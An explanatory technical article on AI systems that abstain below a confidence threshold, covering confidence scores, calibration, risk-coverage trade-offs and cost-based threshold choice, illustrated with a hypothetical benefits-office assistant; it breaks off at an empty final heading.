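# Designing AI systems to abstain below a confidence threshold, and auditing whether they abstained too often

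## What it means for an AI system to abstain

An AI system abstains when it declines to answer because its confidence in the answer is too low. Most systems lack that option by default. A classifier that reads handwriting assigns a letter even to an illegible smudge, and a language model usually answers a question about an obscure regulation fluently, whether or not the answer is right. Abstention adds an "I don't know" output and a rule for when to use it. Such rules are studied under several names, including selective prediction, selective classification and machine learning with a reject option. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual motive, which is that a wrong prediction can do serious harm in fields such as medical diagnosis and engineering, and a human expert could take the cases the model is likely to get wrong.

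### The parts of an abstaining system

A predictor, such as a classifier or a language model, produces an answer for each case. The system also computes a confidence score, which estimates how likely the answer is to be right. A gate compares this score with a threshold that the designers chose in advance. If the score reaches the threshold, the user sees the answer. Otherwise, the system abstains and passes the case to a fallback, such as a human reviewer, a larger model or a request for more information. The answer that the user never sees is called the withheld answer.

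Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, write the same arrangement as a pair of functions (f, g). The classifier f maps a case x to a label. The gate g(x) equals 1 when the confidence score κ(x) is at least the threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The system outputs f(x) when g(x) = 1 and "don't know" when g(x) = 0. Their method requires κ to rank safer answers above riskier ones, but κ need not be a true probability. A threshold of 0.80 therefore does not by itself guarantee that answers scoring just above it are right 80 percent of the time.

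In a hypothetical example, a benefits office runs an assistant, built on a language model, that answers claimants' questions about eligibility, payments and deadlines. The assistant receives 10,000 questions a month and abstains when its confidence is below 0.80. It abstains on 2,500 of the questions and sends them to the office's caseworkers.

The gate can also come before the predictor or be part of the same model. Hendrickx and colleagues, who call the gate a rejector, distinguish three designs by how data flows between it and the predictor. A separated rejector inspects each case first and passes only acceptable ones to the predictor. A dependent rejector judges the predictor's output, as the benefits assistant's gate does. In an integrated design, a single model outputs either an answer or a rejection, and nobody can tell the two components apart from outside. A language model that has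 learned to write "I don't know" by itself is an example. Only the dependent design routinely leaves a withheld answer to examine when someone later checks the abstentions, because a separated rejector stops the case before the predictor runs and an integrated model outputs the abstention as its prediction.

### Coverage and selective risk

Two numbers describe how an abstaining system performs. Coverage is the share of all cases that the system answers. Selective risk is the error rate among the cases that it answers. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, state both as simple counts. With C right answers, E wrong answers and N cases in all,

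coverage = (C + E) / N

selective risk = E / (C + E)

Suppose the benefits office takes ten questions, looks up the correct reply to each, and compares it with what the assistant gave or would have given.

| Question | Confidence score | Assistant's answer | Output at threshold 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | right | answer |
| 2 | 0.95 | right | answer |
| 3 | 0.93 | right | answer |
| 4 | 0.90 | right | answer |
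| 5 | 0.88 | wrong | answer |
| 6 | 0.85 | right | answer |
| 7 | 0.82 | right | answer |
| 8 | 0.74 | right | abstention |
| 9 | 0.66 | wrong | abstention |
| 10 | 0.41 | wrong | abstention |

The assistant answers seven questions, so coverage is 7/10, or 70 percent. One of the seven answers is wrong, so selective risk is 1/7, about 14 percent. Without a gate, the assistant would have answered all ten questions and got three wrong, an error rate of 30 percent.

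Raising the threshold to 0.90 leaves four answers, all of them right. Selective risk falls to zero and coverage to 40 percent, and the assistant now withholds three answers that were right. This is the usual trade-off of fewer answers for fewer errors. Lowering the original threshold to 0.70 instead lets the assistant also answer question 8, which it gets right. Coverage rises to 80 percent and, less expectedly, selective risk drops to 1/8, or 12.5 percent. A drop like this is chance in ten cases, but in ten thousand it would suggest that the confidence score ranks cases badly around that level.

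Neither coverage nor selective risk means much alone. A system that always abstains makes no errors, but its coverage is zero and its selective risk is undefined because there are no answers to divide by. A sensible threshold can also withhold some correct answers. *Optimum Reject Options for Prototype-based Classification* (2015) separates true rejects, which withhold errors, from false rejects, which withhold correct answers, and notes that a real reject rule generally discards a few correct answers along with the errors. In the table, questions 9 and 10 are true rejects and question 8 is a false reject.

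### Outputs that resemble abstention

Users can also fail to get a plain answer for reasons other than abstention, and a log that counts those cases as abstentions will mislead its readers. The most common confusion is with refusal on policy grounds. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 sets of closely matched prompts to compare the two. One template asks how to find a person's phone number. If the person is fictional, no answer exists and the model should decline for lack of knowledge. If the person is real and the number private, the model should decline because of a rule. The replies look much alike, and the computations behind them are partly alike too. In each of six models, the researchers measured how the internal activations shift between a prompt that calls for a refusal and a matched harmless prompt.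 At the layer where the shifts for the two kinds of refusal agreed most, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 would mean the same direction. The differences between them emerged mainly in the upper layers.

Researchers disagree about what counts as abstention. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of abstention in language models, defines it as any refusal to answer a query, whether the query is unanswerable, the model is unsure or the answer would do harm. That definition suits a general study of chatbots but is too broad for judging a threshold, because moving the threshold changes only the abstentions that come from low confidence. The survey itself notes that answerability and human values are hard to express as model confidence. If the benefits assistant declines to disclose another claimant's address, no confidence score is involved, so the refusal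 is not evidence about whether 0.80 is the right threshold.

Hedged answers are also hard to classify. Wen and colleagues treat a reply such as "I can't answer, but I suppose it might be..." as partial abstention. *RefusalBench* (2025), a test of when language models decline to answer from unreliable documents, separates the decision to answer or abstain from the confidence a model expresses in words. The second approach is easier to audit. A claimant who reads "you are probably entitled to this, but please check" has received an answer and may act on it, so the reply should count toward coverage and, if it is wrong, toward selective risk.

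Technical failures include timeouts, empty replies and replies that break off halfway. How to count them is a matter of convention, which can change even within one experiment. Terven and colleagues scored an empty or truncated output as an error when a language model answered directly. When a separate filter decided which answers to release, it rejected invalid candidates, so the same kind of fault was counted as an abstention. Both choices are defensible in a benchmark. But in an office's monthly figures, server faults counted as abstentions would look like excessive caution, so failures need their own category.

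### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar cases

Hendrickx and colleagues separate true abstentions into two kinds. One is ambiguity rejection, where the model abstains on inputs in a region where it cannot learn the right relation between input and answer. This happens for two reasons, neither of which more training data of the same kind would fix. Sometimes the input lacks a needed fact, so identical inputs have different correct answers. For example, a claimant may ask whether she will keep her housing payment after her partner moves in, but not mention his income. Other times, the type of model is too simple to capture the real pattern.

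In novelty rejection, the system abstains on cases unlike anything in its training data. A case may be novel because the training set never included that kind of case, a sensor broke, someone built the input to deceive the model, or the world has changed since training. For the benefits assistant, a question about a payment the government introduced last month is novel, even if the claimant words it clearly.

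The two grounds call for different fallbacks, because a follow-up question can settle the first kind of case but will not help with the second. A confidence score is also better at catching the first kind. Most classifiers learn the boundary between labels, and Hendrickx and colleagues point out that such a model can flag cases near the boundary but generally cannot determine whether a case resembles its training data. A novel case may fall far from any boundary and receive a high enough score that the system answers instead of abstaining.

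### From character recognition to language models

The reject option began in character recognition. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, treated reading print as a problem in statistical decision theory because worn print and noise in the reading device made some characters uncertain. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) defines the best system as either the one that minimizes expected loss, given a weight for each consequence of its decisions, or the one that makes the fewest errors at a fixed rejection rate. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derives the general relation between the probability of error and the probability of rejection. Chow's rule, as stated in *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), rejects a case when the probability of its most likely label is below a threshold.

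Engineers soon reported error rates together with reject rates. Casey and Nagy (1966), who worked on printed Chinese characters, obtained a 1 percent error rate with 7 percent rejects on new data. In the early 1990s NIST, the US standards institute, scored competing character-reading systems at a conference held with the Census Bureau. Some entrants supplied a file that marked each character 0 or 1. For characters marked 1, the scorers counted the system's "hypothetical classification" as a reject and ignored whether it was correct. The classification and the true character both remained on file, so anyone could have checked whether the rejected classifications were correct.

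Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the method to deep neural networks in 2017. They preferred a target error rate to explicit costs because costs, such as that of an autopilot disengaging, are often hard to state. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, their network classified about 93.5 percent of validation images correctly. Their procedure then set a threshold for a target error of 1 percent. With that threshold, the system answered on 78.6 percent of the test images, and 0.92 percent of those answers were wrong.

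Abstention methods for language models use both the gate and the integrated design. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) distinguishes methods that place the decision outside the model from methods that train it in. Terven and colleagues tested an external gate on Qwen3-14B, an openly available model, with trivia questions. When they replaced the model's own calibrated score with one from a scorer trained for the gate, coverage rose from 20.2 to 30.9 percent and selective risk fell from 23.0 to 14.5 percent. A better score can therefore improve both numbers at once, whereas moving a threshold normally improves one and worsens the other. The gain carried over only partly to a second set of questions. Under a scoring rule that penalizes errors and gives abstentions zero, the new scorer beat the old one on that set but did worse than a system that always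 abstains.

### Why abstentions need an audit

All of these experiments had an answer key, which a system in use lacks. Without one, people notice the system's wrong answers far more often than its unnecessary abstentions. If the benefits assistant tells a claimant the wrong deadline, she may miss a payment and complain, and the office can trace the error to a particular reply. If the assistant abstains on a question it would have answered correctly, a caseworker sends the correct reply two days later. The claimant has waited and the caseworker has spent ten minutes, but nobody has seen a mistake. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (2023) treats this as a missing-data problem in which every case has a score that the prediction would have earned, but that score is unobserved when the classifier abstains.

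Needless abstentions rarely produce complaints. Wrong answers produce them more often, though many also go unnoticed, as when a claimant is wrongly told she is not entitled and never applies. A team that adjusts its threshold only in response to complaints will therefore tend to raise it.

Any workable threshold will withhold some right answers, so whether a threshold is too high has to be judged over groups of cases. The break-even accuracy is the probability of being right at which answering and abstaining have the same expected loss. A system over-abstains when it withholds answers on a class of cases where those answers would be right more often than the break-even accuracy. It under-abstains when it answers a class of cases where its answers are right less often than that. Benchmarks often use a looser measure. The over-conservativeness score that Wen and colleagues describe is the share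 of questions marked answerable by human labelers on which the model abstained. The score ignores whether the withheld answer was right, so a model that abstains on an answerable question it would have got wrong still counts as too cautious.

The benefits office knows that its assistant's coverage is 75 percent, and it can estimate selective risk by checking a sample of the 7,500 answers. Neither figure depends on whether the 2,500 withheld answers were right, so the monthly report would be the same whether 1,000 of them were right or 2,200. If 1,000 were right, the gate spared claimants 1,500 errors. If 2,200 were right, that is 88 percent of answers that all scored below 0.80, which would mean the confidence scores run too low. The overall figures also may not show that the assistant abstains too often on routine questions about payment dates and too seldom on questions about a rule that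 has just changed.

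## Where the confidence score comes from and how it fails

The benefits assistant abstains when its confidence score is below 0.80. A language model does not produce this score by default, so the team that builds the gate has to choose how to compute it. Five methods are common, and the same answer can reach the threshold under one and fall short under another.

### Five sources of a score

For a classifier, the usual score is the probability of the top class. The classifier computes a raw number called a logit for each possible label. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. Suppose the benefits office also uses a classifier to sort its post, and the logits for one letter are 2 for "appeal", 1 for "change of address" and 0 for "new claim". The probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the score is 0.67. This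 score takes almost no extra computation because the classifier already needs the logits to pick a label. A variant uses the gap between the two highest logits, which is 1 here, but neither version reliably detects novel cases.

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each one. Developers can combine these probabilities into a score for the whole answer, usually by adding their logarithms, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95, the product is 0.68. Products shrink as answers get longer, so many developers use the geometric mean instead, which here is 0.88. If the threshold is between 0.68 and 0.88, the assistant abstains when scored by the product but answers when scored by the geometric mean. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026)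 shows that the score also depends on the prompt and on which token it comes from, and describes a published method that specifies neither.

Anyone who runs the model can get token probabilities with almost no extra computation, but many commercial services do not provide them. These probabilities also depend on wording. If a model can phrase the same deadline in ten ways, each phrasing may have a low probability even when the model's confidence in the date is high. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and use the probability of the token "True" as the score. This takes one more short call to the model.

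Agreement among repeated samples also gets around the wording problem. The system puts the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and measures how far the answers agree. The best-known version is semantic entropy, which first groups the answers that mean the same thing. In its simplest form, it then computes

H = −Σ p ln p

where p is each group's share of the samples. Suppose the assistant answers a question about the appeal deadline ten times. Seven answers mean one month, two mean two weeks and one means three months. H is then 0.80, compared with 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. Turning entropy into a confidence score requires another choice. Dividing by the maximum and subtracting from 1 gives 0.65, while e^(−H) gives 0.45. Neither is the probability that "one month" is right.

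*Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that semantic entropy with five samples costs 6 times as much as a single answer, and with ten samples 11 times as much. The extra expense can be worthwhile, because on long open-ended answers from 12 models that handle both images and text, scores from repeated sampling separated right from wrong answers best, while the models' stated confidence did little better than chance. But sampling cannot catch an error that the model makes every time. If the model learned a deadline that has since changed, all ten answers will give the old one.

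The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. The prompt in *BaseCal* (2026) gives the model the question and its answer, and asks only for the probability, between 0.0 and 1.0, that the answer is correct. This works with any model and adds only a few tokens. But the result depends on how the request is worded, and *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that most benchmarks try only one wording. Models also tend to repeat a few round numbers, so many cases get the same score. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a finer version, which averages the values of all ten digits that could follow "0.", weighted by the probability the model gives each digit. If the model gives 9 a probability of 0.6, 8 a probability of 0.3 and 7 a probability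 of 0.1, and each digit stands for the middle of its range, the score is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.90.

A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that takes a language model's internal activations as input. Developers collect a set of the model's answers, mark each one right or wrong, and train the probe to predict the mark. Probes are useful because activations can contain information about whether an answer is true that is missing from the text. Running a trained probe adds almost no computation. However, developers need marked answers and access to the model's internals, and they have to train a new probe for each model.

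### Calibration and ranking

A useful score has two separate properties, calibration and ranking. Calibration means that scores match accuracy, so that 80 percent of the answers scored 0.80 are right. Ranking means that right answers score above wrong ones. The ten questions that the benefits office checked can illustrate both. The right answers scored 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.85, 0.82 and 0.74, and the wrong ones scored 0.88, 0.66 and 0.41.

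The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into groups by score and averages the difference between each group's mean score and its accuracy, weighted by group size.

| Group | Answers | Mean score | Share right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and above | 7 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| Below 0.80 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

ECE = (7/10 × 0.04) + (3/10 × 0.27) = 0.11

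The scores are too high in both groups, by about 11 percentage points on average. A real evaluation needs far more answers and usually ten or more groups, and the result depends somewhat on where the groups begin and end.

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random one 0.5. Seven right answers and three wrong ones make 21 pairs. The right answer scores higher in 18 of them. In the other three, a wrong answer that scored 0.88 beats a right answer that scored lower. AUROC is therefore 18/21, or 0.86.

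A score can be well calibrated without ranking answers well, and it can rank them well without being calibrated. If the assistant gave every question a score of 0.70, its ECE would be zero, because seven of the ten answers are right, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and no threshold could separate good answers from bad. If it halved its original scores instead, ECE would rise to 0.29 in the same two groups, but AUROC would stay at 0.86. A threshold of 0.41 would then let through the same seven answers that 0.80 did before. The available combinations of coverage and selective risk therefore depend on ranking. Calibration matters for interpreting the threshold, because a score of 0.80 should mean an 80% chance that the answer is right.

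One confidence score can separate right answers from wrong ones better than another and still be less well calibrated. On one set of questions in *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), a benchmark of uncertainty methods for language models, semantic entropy had a slightly better AUROC than the probability of the whole answer (0.70 against 0.68) but a worse ECE (0.66 against 0.52). On another set, semantic entropy's AUROC was 0.46, so right answers tended to get slightly lower confidence scores than wrong ones. A team therefore has to test a score on its own questions.

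### What temperature scaling can repair

Temperature scaling is the most widely used repair for poor calibration. It divides every logit z by the same positive number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

p_j = exp(z_j / T) / Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

Developers choose T using cases with known answers. A value above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together, which helps when the scores are too high. In a classifier with two labels, if the logits for one case differ by 2, the top-class probability is 0.88 at T = 1 and 0.73 at T = 2. If the logits for another case differ by 1, the probability falls from 0.73 to 0.62. Both scores fall, but the first case still ranks above the second.

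Any correction that stretches or squeezes a fixed score without changing the order of the cases leaves AUROC and the selective risk at any given coverage unchanged. The number of abstentions at a fixed threshold can still change a great deal. With the threshold at 0.80, the classifier answered the first case before the correction but abstains on it afterward.

Temperature scaling can change the order of cases by confidence when a classifier has three or more labels and developers recompute the top probability from the rescaled logits. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give an example of two cases with logits (−2, −3, −3) and (0, −0.1, −3). At T = 1 the first case scores 0.576 and the second 0.512. At T = 3 they score 0.411 and 0.428, which reverses their order. Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are very rare because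 the two scores are equal only at isolated temperatures. That argument is weaker than it looks, since a pair swaps whenever the temperature at which its scores are equal lies between the old temperature and the new one. Their experiments, described below, are better evidence that the effect is small.

Some other calibration methods can damage the ranking. Histogram binning replaces each score with the average accuracy of its group, so all cases in a group get the same score and the gate can't rank them against each other. Rabanser's doctoral thesis lists a form of binning among the ways to improve ranking, but the paper with Papernot advises against it, citing tests by other researchers.

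### Stated confidence and token probabilities

Developers who cannot get token probabilities often use the model's stated confidence instead. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested whether the two measure the same thing. In the first phase, a model answered a question and then rated its confidence, without knowing it could later abstain. Kumaran also recorded the probabilities of the answer options and calibrated them by temperature scaling on separate questions. In the second phase, the model saw its own answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Kumaran could then compare each score with whether the answer was right and whether the model later stood by it.

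Four models that answer without step-by-step reasoning, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4, each answered two sets of multiple-choice questions. Across the eight combinations of model and question set, token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80. Confidence ratings did this less well, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.65 on a ten-step verbal scale and 0.51 to 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 100. The verbal ratings predicted the model's later choice better than they predicted correctness, by a median of 0.13 in AUROC, compared with a difference of only 0.02 for token probabilities.

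This result could arise even if stated confidence is just a noisy estimate of correctness. If a model abstains whenever its stated confidence is below some level, that confidence will predict the choice better than it predicts correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the verbal ratings that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the later choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median for correctness was 0.49, about the level of chance. After Kumaran instead removed the part of the token probabilities that verbal ratings could account for, the token probabilities still predicted correctness, with an AUROC of 0.69. This agrees with *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), which had found that stated confidence helps predict abstention although it predicts accuracy less well.

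Token probabilities were the better choice for these four models because a gate has to separate right answers from wrong ones. A probe on Gemma 4's activations predicted correctness with an AUROC of about 0.66, roughly the same as the other scores combined.

Token scores did not have this advantage in models that reason step by step before they answer. Kumaran could compare both scores in seven combinations of reasoning model and question set, and stated confidence predicted correctness better in four of them. This is probably because these models settle most of their uncertainty while reasoning, so the probabilities at the final answer reveal little. The token scores for the first four models also came from a short list of answer options, whereas the benefits assistant writes free text. The office would do best to compare both scores on a few hundred of its own questions.

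### Why a real system falls short of a perfect one

Rabanser and Papernot compare an abstaining classifier with an ideal one that makes the same predictions but ranks every right answer above every wrong one. If a fraction a of all the predictions are right, the ideal classifier makes no errors at coverage up to a. At any higher coverage c, it has to include wrong answers, and its accuracy is a/c. The benefits assistant got seven of ten questions right, so the ideal classifier would be 100 percent accurate at 70 percent coverage. The assistant was right on six of the seven questions it answered, or 86 percent, which is 14 percentage points below the ideal. At 80 percent coverage, the ideal accuracy is 0.7/0.8, or 87.5 percent. The assistant matches this because its eight highest-scoring answers include all seven right ones.

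The analysis traces the gap to five sources. Bayes noise corresponds to a missing fact and approximation error to an overly simple model, the two causes of ambiguity rejection. A more capable model reduces only the approximation error.

Ranking error is the accuracy the system loses by answering the wrong cases. At a given coverage, it is the average probability of being right among the cases the system should have answered, minus the average among those it did answer. A score that uses better information about each case can reduce this error, but rescaling the existing score cannot.

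Statistical noise comes from measuring the system on a limited number of cases. It shrinks with the square root of that number, so halving the noise takes four times as many cases. Deployment slack covers the remaining practical problems, mainly imperfect training and differences between the test data and the cases in use, but also tied scores and error in the threshold. If the office picks a threshold for 75 percent coverage using 400 questions, the actual coverage will typically be off by about √(0.75 × 0.25 / 400), or 2 percentage points, which is around 200 questions a month.

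The five terms add up to an upper limit on the gap, so they do not give each cause's exact share of it. They also affect one another, since a more capable model often ranks its answers better. The decomposition is most useful as a list of possible causes, each with a different remedy.

To test the effect of calibration, Rabanser and Papernot trained networks of different sizes on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. They compared the plain top-class probability with a temperature-scaled version and with a deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of five separately trained networks. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, the doctoral thesis, reports these figures for two of the networks, with the gap averaged over all levels of coverage:

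| Network | Score | ECE | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | top-class probability | 0.142 | 0.086 |
| Small network | after temperature scaling | 0.008 | 0.085 |
| Small network | ensemble of five | 0.019 | 0.065 |
| ResNet-18 | top-class probability | 0.052 | 0.033 |
| ResNet-18 | after temperature scaling | 0.045 | 0.033 |
| ResNet-18 | ensemble of five | 0.026 | 0.026 |

Temperature scaling removed almost all of the small network's calibration error but left its gap essentially unchanged. The ensemble reduced the gap by about a quarter, but it requires training and running five networks.

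To detect ranking error, Rabanser and Papernot also train a second model to predict, from the classifier's internal features, which cases the classifier will get wrong. If this model predicts errors better than the classifier's own score does, the score omits useful information. On CIFAR-100, the second model predicted errors much better than the plain and temperature-scaled scores did, but only slightly better than the ensemble's score. These results come mainly from image classifiers, and the paper includes only a preliminary test on language models.

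### When the cases or the model change

Every measurement of a confidence score describes one model on one kind of case. The cases can change while the correct answers stay the same, which researchers call covariate shift. This would happen at the benefits office if claimants began dictating their questions by phone, with transcription errors and no punctuation, but the rules stayed the same.

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, look for scores that hold up under such a shift. They start from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about statistical tests. It implies that the best possible score for a case x is a likelihood ratio,

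s(x) = p_c(x) / p_w(x)

where p_c describes how common such a case is among those the classifier gets right, and p_w how common it is among those it gets wrong. Any score that puts cases in the same order is equally good. Nobody knows the exact ratio, so Heng and Soh approximate it from training examples. The score is high if a new case resembles examples that the classifier got right, and low if it resembles examples that it got wrong. They get the best results by combining this with the gap between the two highest logits.

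Heng and Soh tested an image classifier called EVA first on ordinary photographs and then on a mixture of photographs and sketches. Selective risk, averaged over all levels of coverage, rose from 3.3 to 8.2 percent when the score was the top-class probability, and from 2.3 to 5.5 percent with one of the combined scores. Some increase was inevitable with any score, because the classifier makes more mistakes on sketches. They therefore also report a normalized measure of the ranking, on which 0 is perfect and 1 is random. It rose from 0.256 to 0.319 for the top-class probability and from 0.155 to 0.172 for the combined score, so the shift also worsened the ranking, but less for the combined score. The benefit of combined scores was much smaller for text. On product reviews from unfamiliar sources, the best one reduced average selective risk only from 13.9 to 13.6 percent. They leave generative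 language models to future work.

Rabanser and Papernot saw the same deterioration with increasingly corrupted photographs and with tissue images from a different hospital. Calibration also gets worse. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, a score based on agreement among samples had an ECE of about 18 percent on familiar kinds of questions and 31 percent on unfamiliar ones. At the benefits office, answers scoring 0.85 might be right 85 percent of the time in spring and 65 percent of the time after the rules change. The assistant would still release them, and its coverage might not change.

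Replacing the model can change what the threshold means, even when the new model is better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) asked 15 leading language models to state their confidence on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them unanswerable. It graded them by Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and states its confidence accordingly.

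In a more extreme case from Kumaran's experiments, Gemma 4 gave a confidence of 100 out of 100 for more than 98 percent of its answers on one of the two question sets. Gemma 3, an earlier model in the same family, did not do this. If a team had switched from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 and kept a threshold of 80, its system would have almost stopped abstaining. Smaller changes, such as a new prompt or a different number of samples, can also change the scores.

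The office has to set the threshold again for the new model, using that model's scores on recent questions with known answers. Adjusting the threshold so that the new model also answers 75 percent of questions would keep the caseworkers' workload the same, but it could cause other problems. If the new model is more accurate, the assistant would withhold answers that are now good enough to release, and if its scores are worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones, the assistant would release more errors.

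## Choosing the threshold from the costs of error and abstention

Whether 0.80 is the right threshold for the benefits assistant depends on the costs of its mistakes and its hand-offs. If the office can measure both costs on the same scale, it can find the right threshold with a short calculation.

### Chow's rule

Let p be the probability that an answer is right, C_e the cost of an error and C_a the cost of an abstention, and let a right answer cost nothing. Answering has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_e. Abstaining costs C_a whatever p is. The system should therefore abstain when

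(1 − p) × C_e > C_a

which rearranges to

p < 1 − C_a / C_e

The right-hand side is the break-even accuracy. This is Chow's rule with the threshold derived from costs.

Suppose the office assigns a cost of 10 to an error and 2 to a hand-off. The break-even accuracy is 1 − 2/10, or 80 percent. An answer with a 70 percent chance of being right has an expected cost of 3, which is more than the 2 for a hand-off, so the assistant should hand off. At 90 percent the expected cost is 1, so it should answer. Only the ratio of the two costs affects the threshold, so costs of 50 and 10 would give the same one.

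This calculation assumes that caseworkers are always right. If they get 5 percent of the questions they receive wrong, the expected cost of each hand-off rises by 0.05 × 10, or 0.5, to 2.5, and the break-even accuracy falls to 0.75. In general, a caseworker error rate of h lowers the break-even accuracy by h. This rate should be measured on handed-off questions, which are probably harder than average. If caseworkers got 20 percent of those wrong, the break-even accuracy would be 0.60.

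Hendrickx and colleagues note that abstaining must cost more than a right answer and less than an error. With two possible labels, it must also cost less than half as much as an error. If it cost more, the system would never abstain, because the more likely label always has a probability of at least 0.5.

When the two possible errors on a yes-or-no question differ in cost, the rule needs two thresholds, the general form that *MOBA* (2019) describes. Suppose that wrongly telling a claimant she is entitled costs 5, because she applies and the office turns her down. Wrongly telling her she is not entitled costs 20, because she never applies. If a hand-off costs 2, the assistant should say yes when the probability of entitlement is at least 1 − 2/5, or 0.60. It should say no when that probability is at most 2/20, or 0.10, and abstain in between.

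Chow's rule does not need an exact probability for every case. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, if abstaining costs a fifth as much as an error, it is enough to know whether the probability of a correct answer is above 0.8. The decision is the same at 0.88 as at 0.96. But the confidence score must be accurate near 0.8. Suppose an error costs the office 10 and handing a case off costs 2. If answers scoring 0.80 are right only 70 percent of the time, giving them costs 3 each on average, which is more than handing them off.

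Hendrickx and colleagues consider Chow's rule inappropriate for scores estimated from data, which includes every score used in practice. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) makes the same objection and reports that thresholds chosen from measured error rates have done better on real datasets. The objection applies to using 0.80 directly as the score cut-off. The break-even accuracy is still 0.80, and the office can find the score at which measured accuracy falls to that level.

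### The risk-coverage curve

Suppose staff check the assistant's answers to 1,000 past questions, including those it would have withheld. They then count the errors and abstentions that each of several thresholds would have produced.

| Threshold | Answers | Errors | Selective risk | Total cost, hand-off at 2 | Total cost, hand-off at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 10 | 2.0% | 1,100 | 1,350 |
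| 0.90 | 630 | 20 | 3.2% | 940 | 1,125 |
| 0.80 | 750 | 38 | 5.1% | 880 | 1,005 |
| 0.75 | 800 | 49 | 6.1% | 890 | 990 |
| 0.60 | 880 | 75 | 8.5% | 990 | 1,050 |
| none | 1,000 | 147 | 14.7% | 1,470 | 1,470 |

Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. Each threshold is one point on the curve, and a better score or model lowers the whole curve. In one comparison by Geifman and El-Yaniv on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, the network answered 60 percent of cases. Its error rate on the answered cases was 10 percent when the score was the top-class probability, and more than 20 percent when the score was based on how much the output varied when parts of the network were randomly switched off.

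The curve shows the available combinations, and the cost columns show which one to choose. Total cost is lowest at 0.80 when a hand-off costs 2 and at 0.75 when it costs 2.5, as Chow's rule predicts for a calibrated score. Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.75 releases 50 more answers, 11 of them wrong. Those errors add 110 to the total cost, while avoiding 50 hand-offs saves 100 if each costs 2 and 125 if each costs 2.5.

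Because this method works from counts, it finds a good threshold even when the scores are badly calibrated, but it needs enough cases. When a hand-off costs 2, the total costs at 0.80 and 0.75 differ by the cost of a single error, so 1,000 questions are too few to distinguish reliably between these two thresholds.

At a threshold of 0.80, the least certain answers that the assistant releases have a 20 percent chance of being wrong. This figure is often mistaken for the selective risk, which is the error rate across all released answers and is only 5.1 percent in the table.

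### Fixing an error rate or a workload instead

Many organizations cannot say what an error costs, but they know what error rate they can accept or how many cases their staff can handle. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes two alternatives to Chow's cost-based model that use these limits instead. In the bounded-improvement model, the designer sets a maximum selective risk, and the system answers as many cases as possible within that limit. In the bounded-coverage model, the designer sets a minimum coverage and makes selective risk as low as possible.

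If the benefits office decides that at most 5 percent of answers may be wrong, the threshold has to be slightly above 0.80. If instead it starts from the 1,200 of 10,000 questions its caseworkers can take each month, coverage has to be at least 88 percent, so the threshold is 0.60 and selective risk is 8.5 percent. A workload limit is easy to apply because it requires only the confidence scores, not the correct answers. But it can let through many errors in a month when the questions are unusually hard and withhold many good answers when they are easy.

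Both methods still assign a cost to errors, because every threshold implies one. With a calibrated score and an error cost of 10, a threshold of 0.60 minimizes expected cost only if a hand-off costs 4. The shortage of caseworkers has in effect doubled the cost of a hand-off. If an office thinks 4 is too high, it has a reason to hire more caseworkers, but moving the threshold would not solve its problem.

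### A threshold with a statistical guarantee

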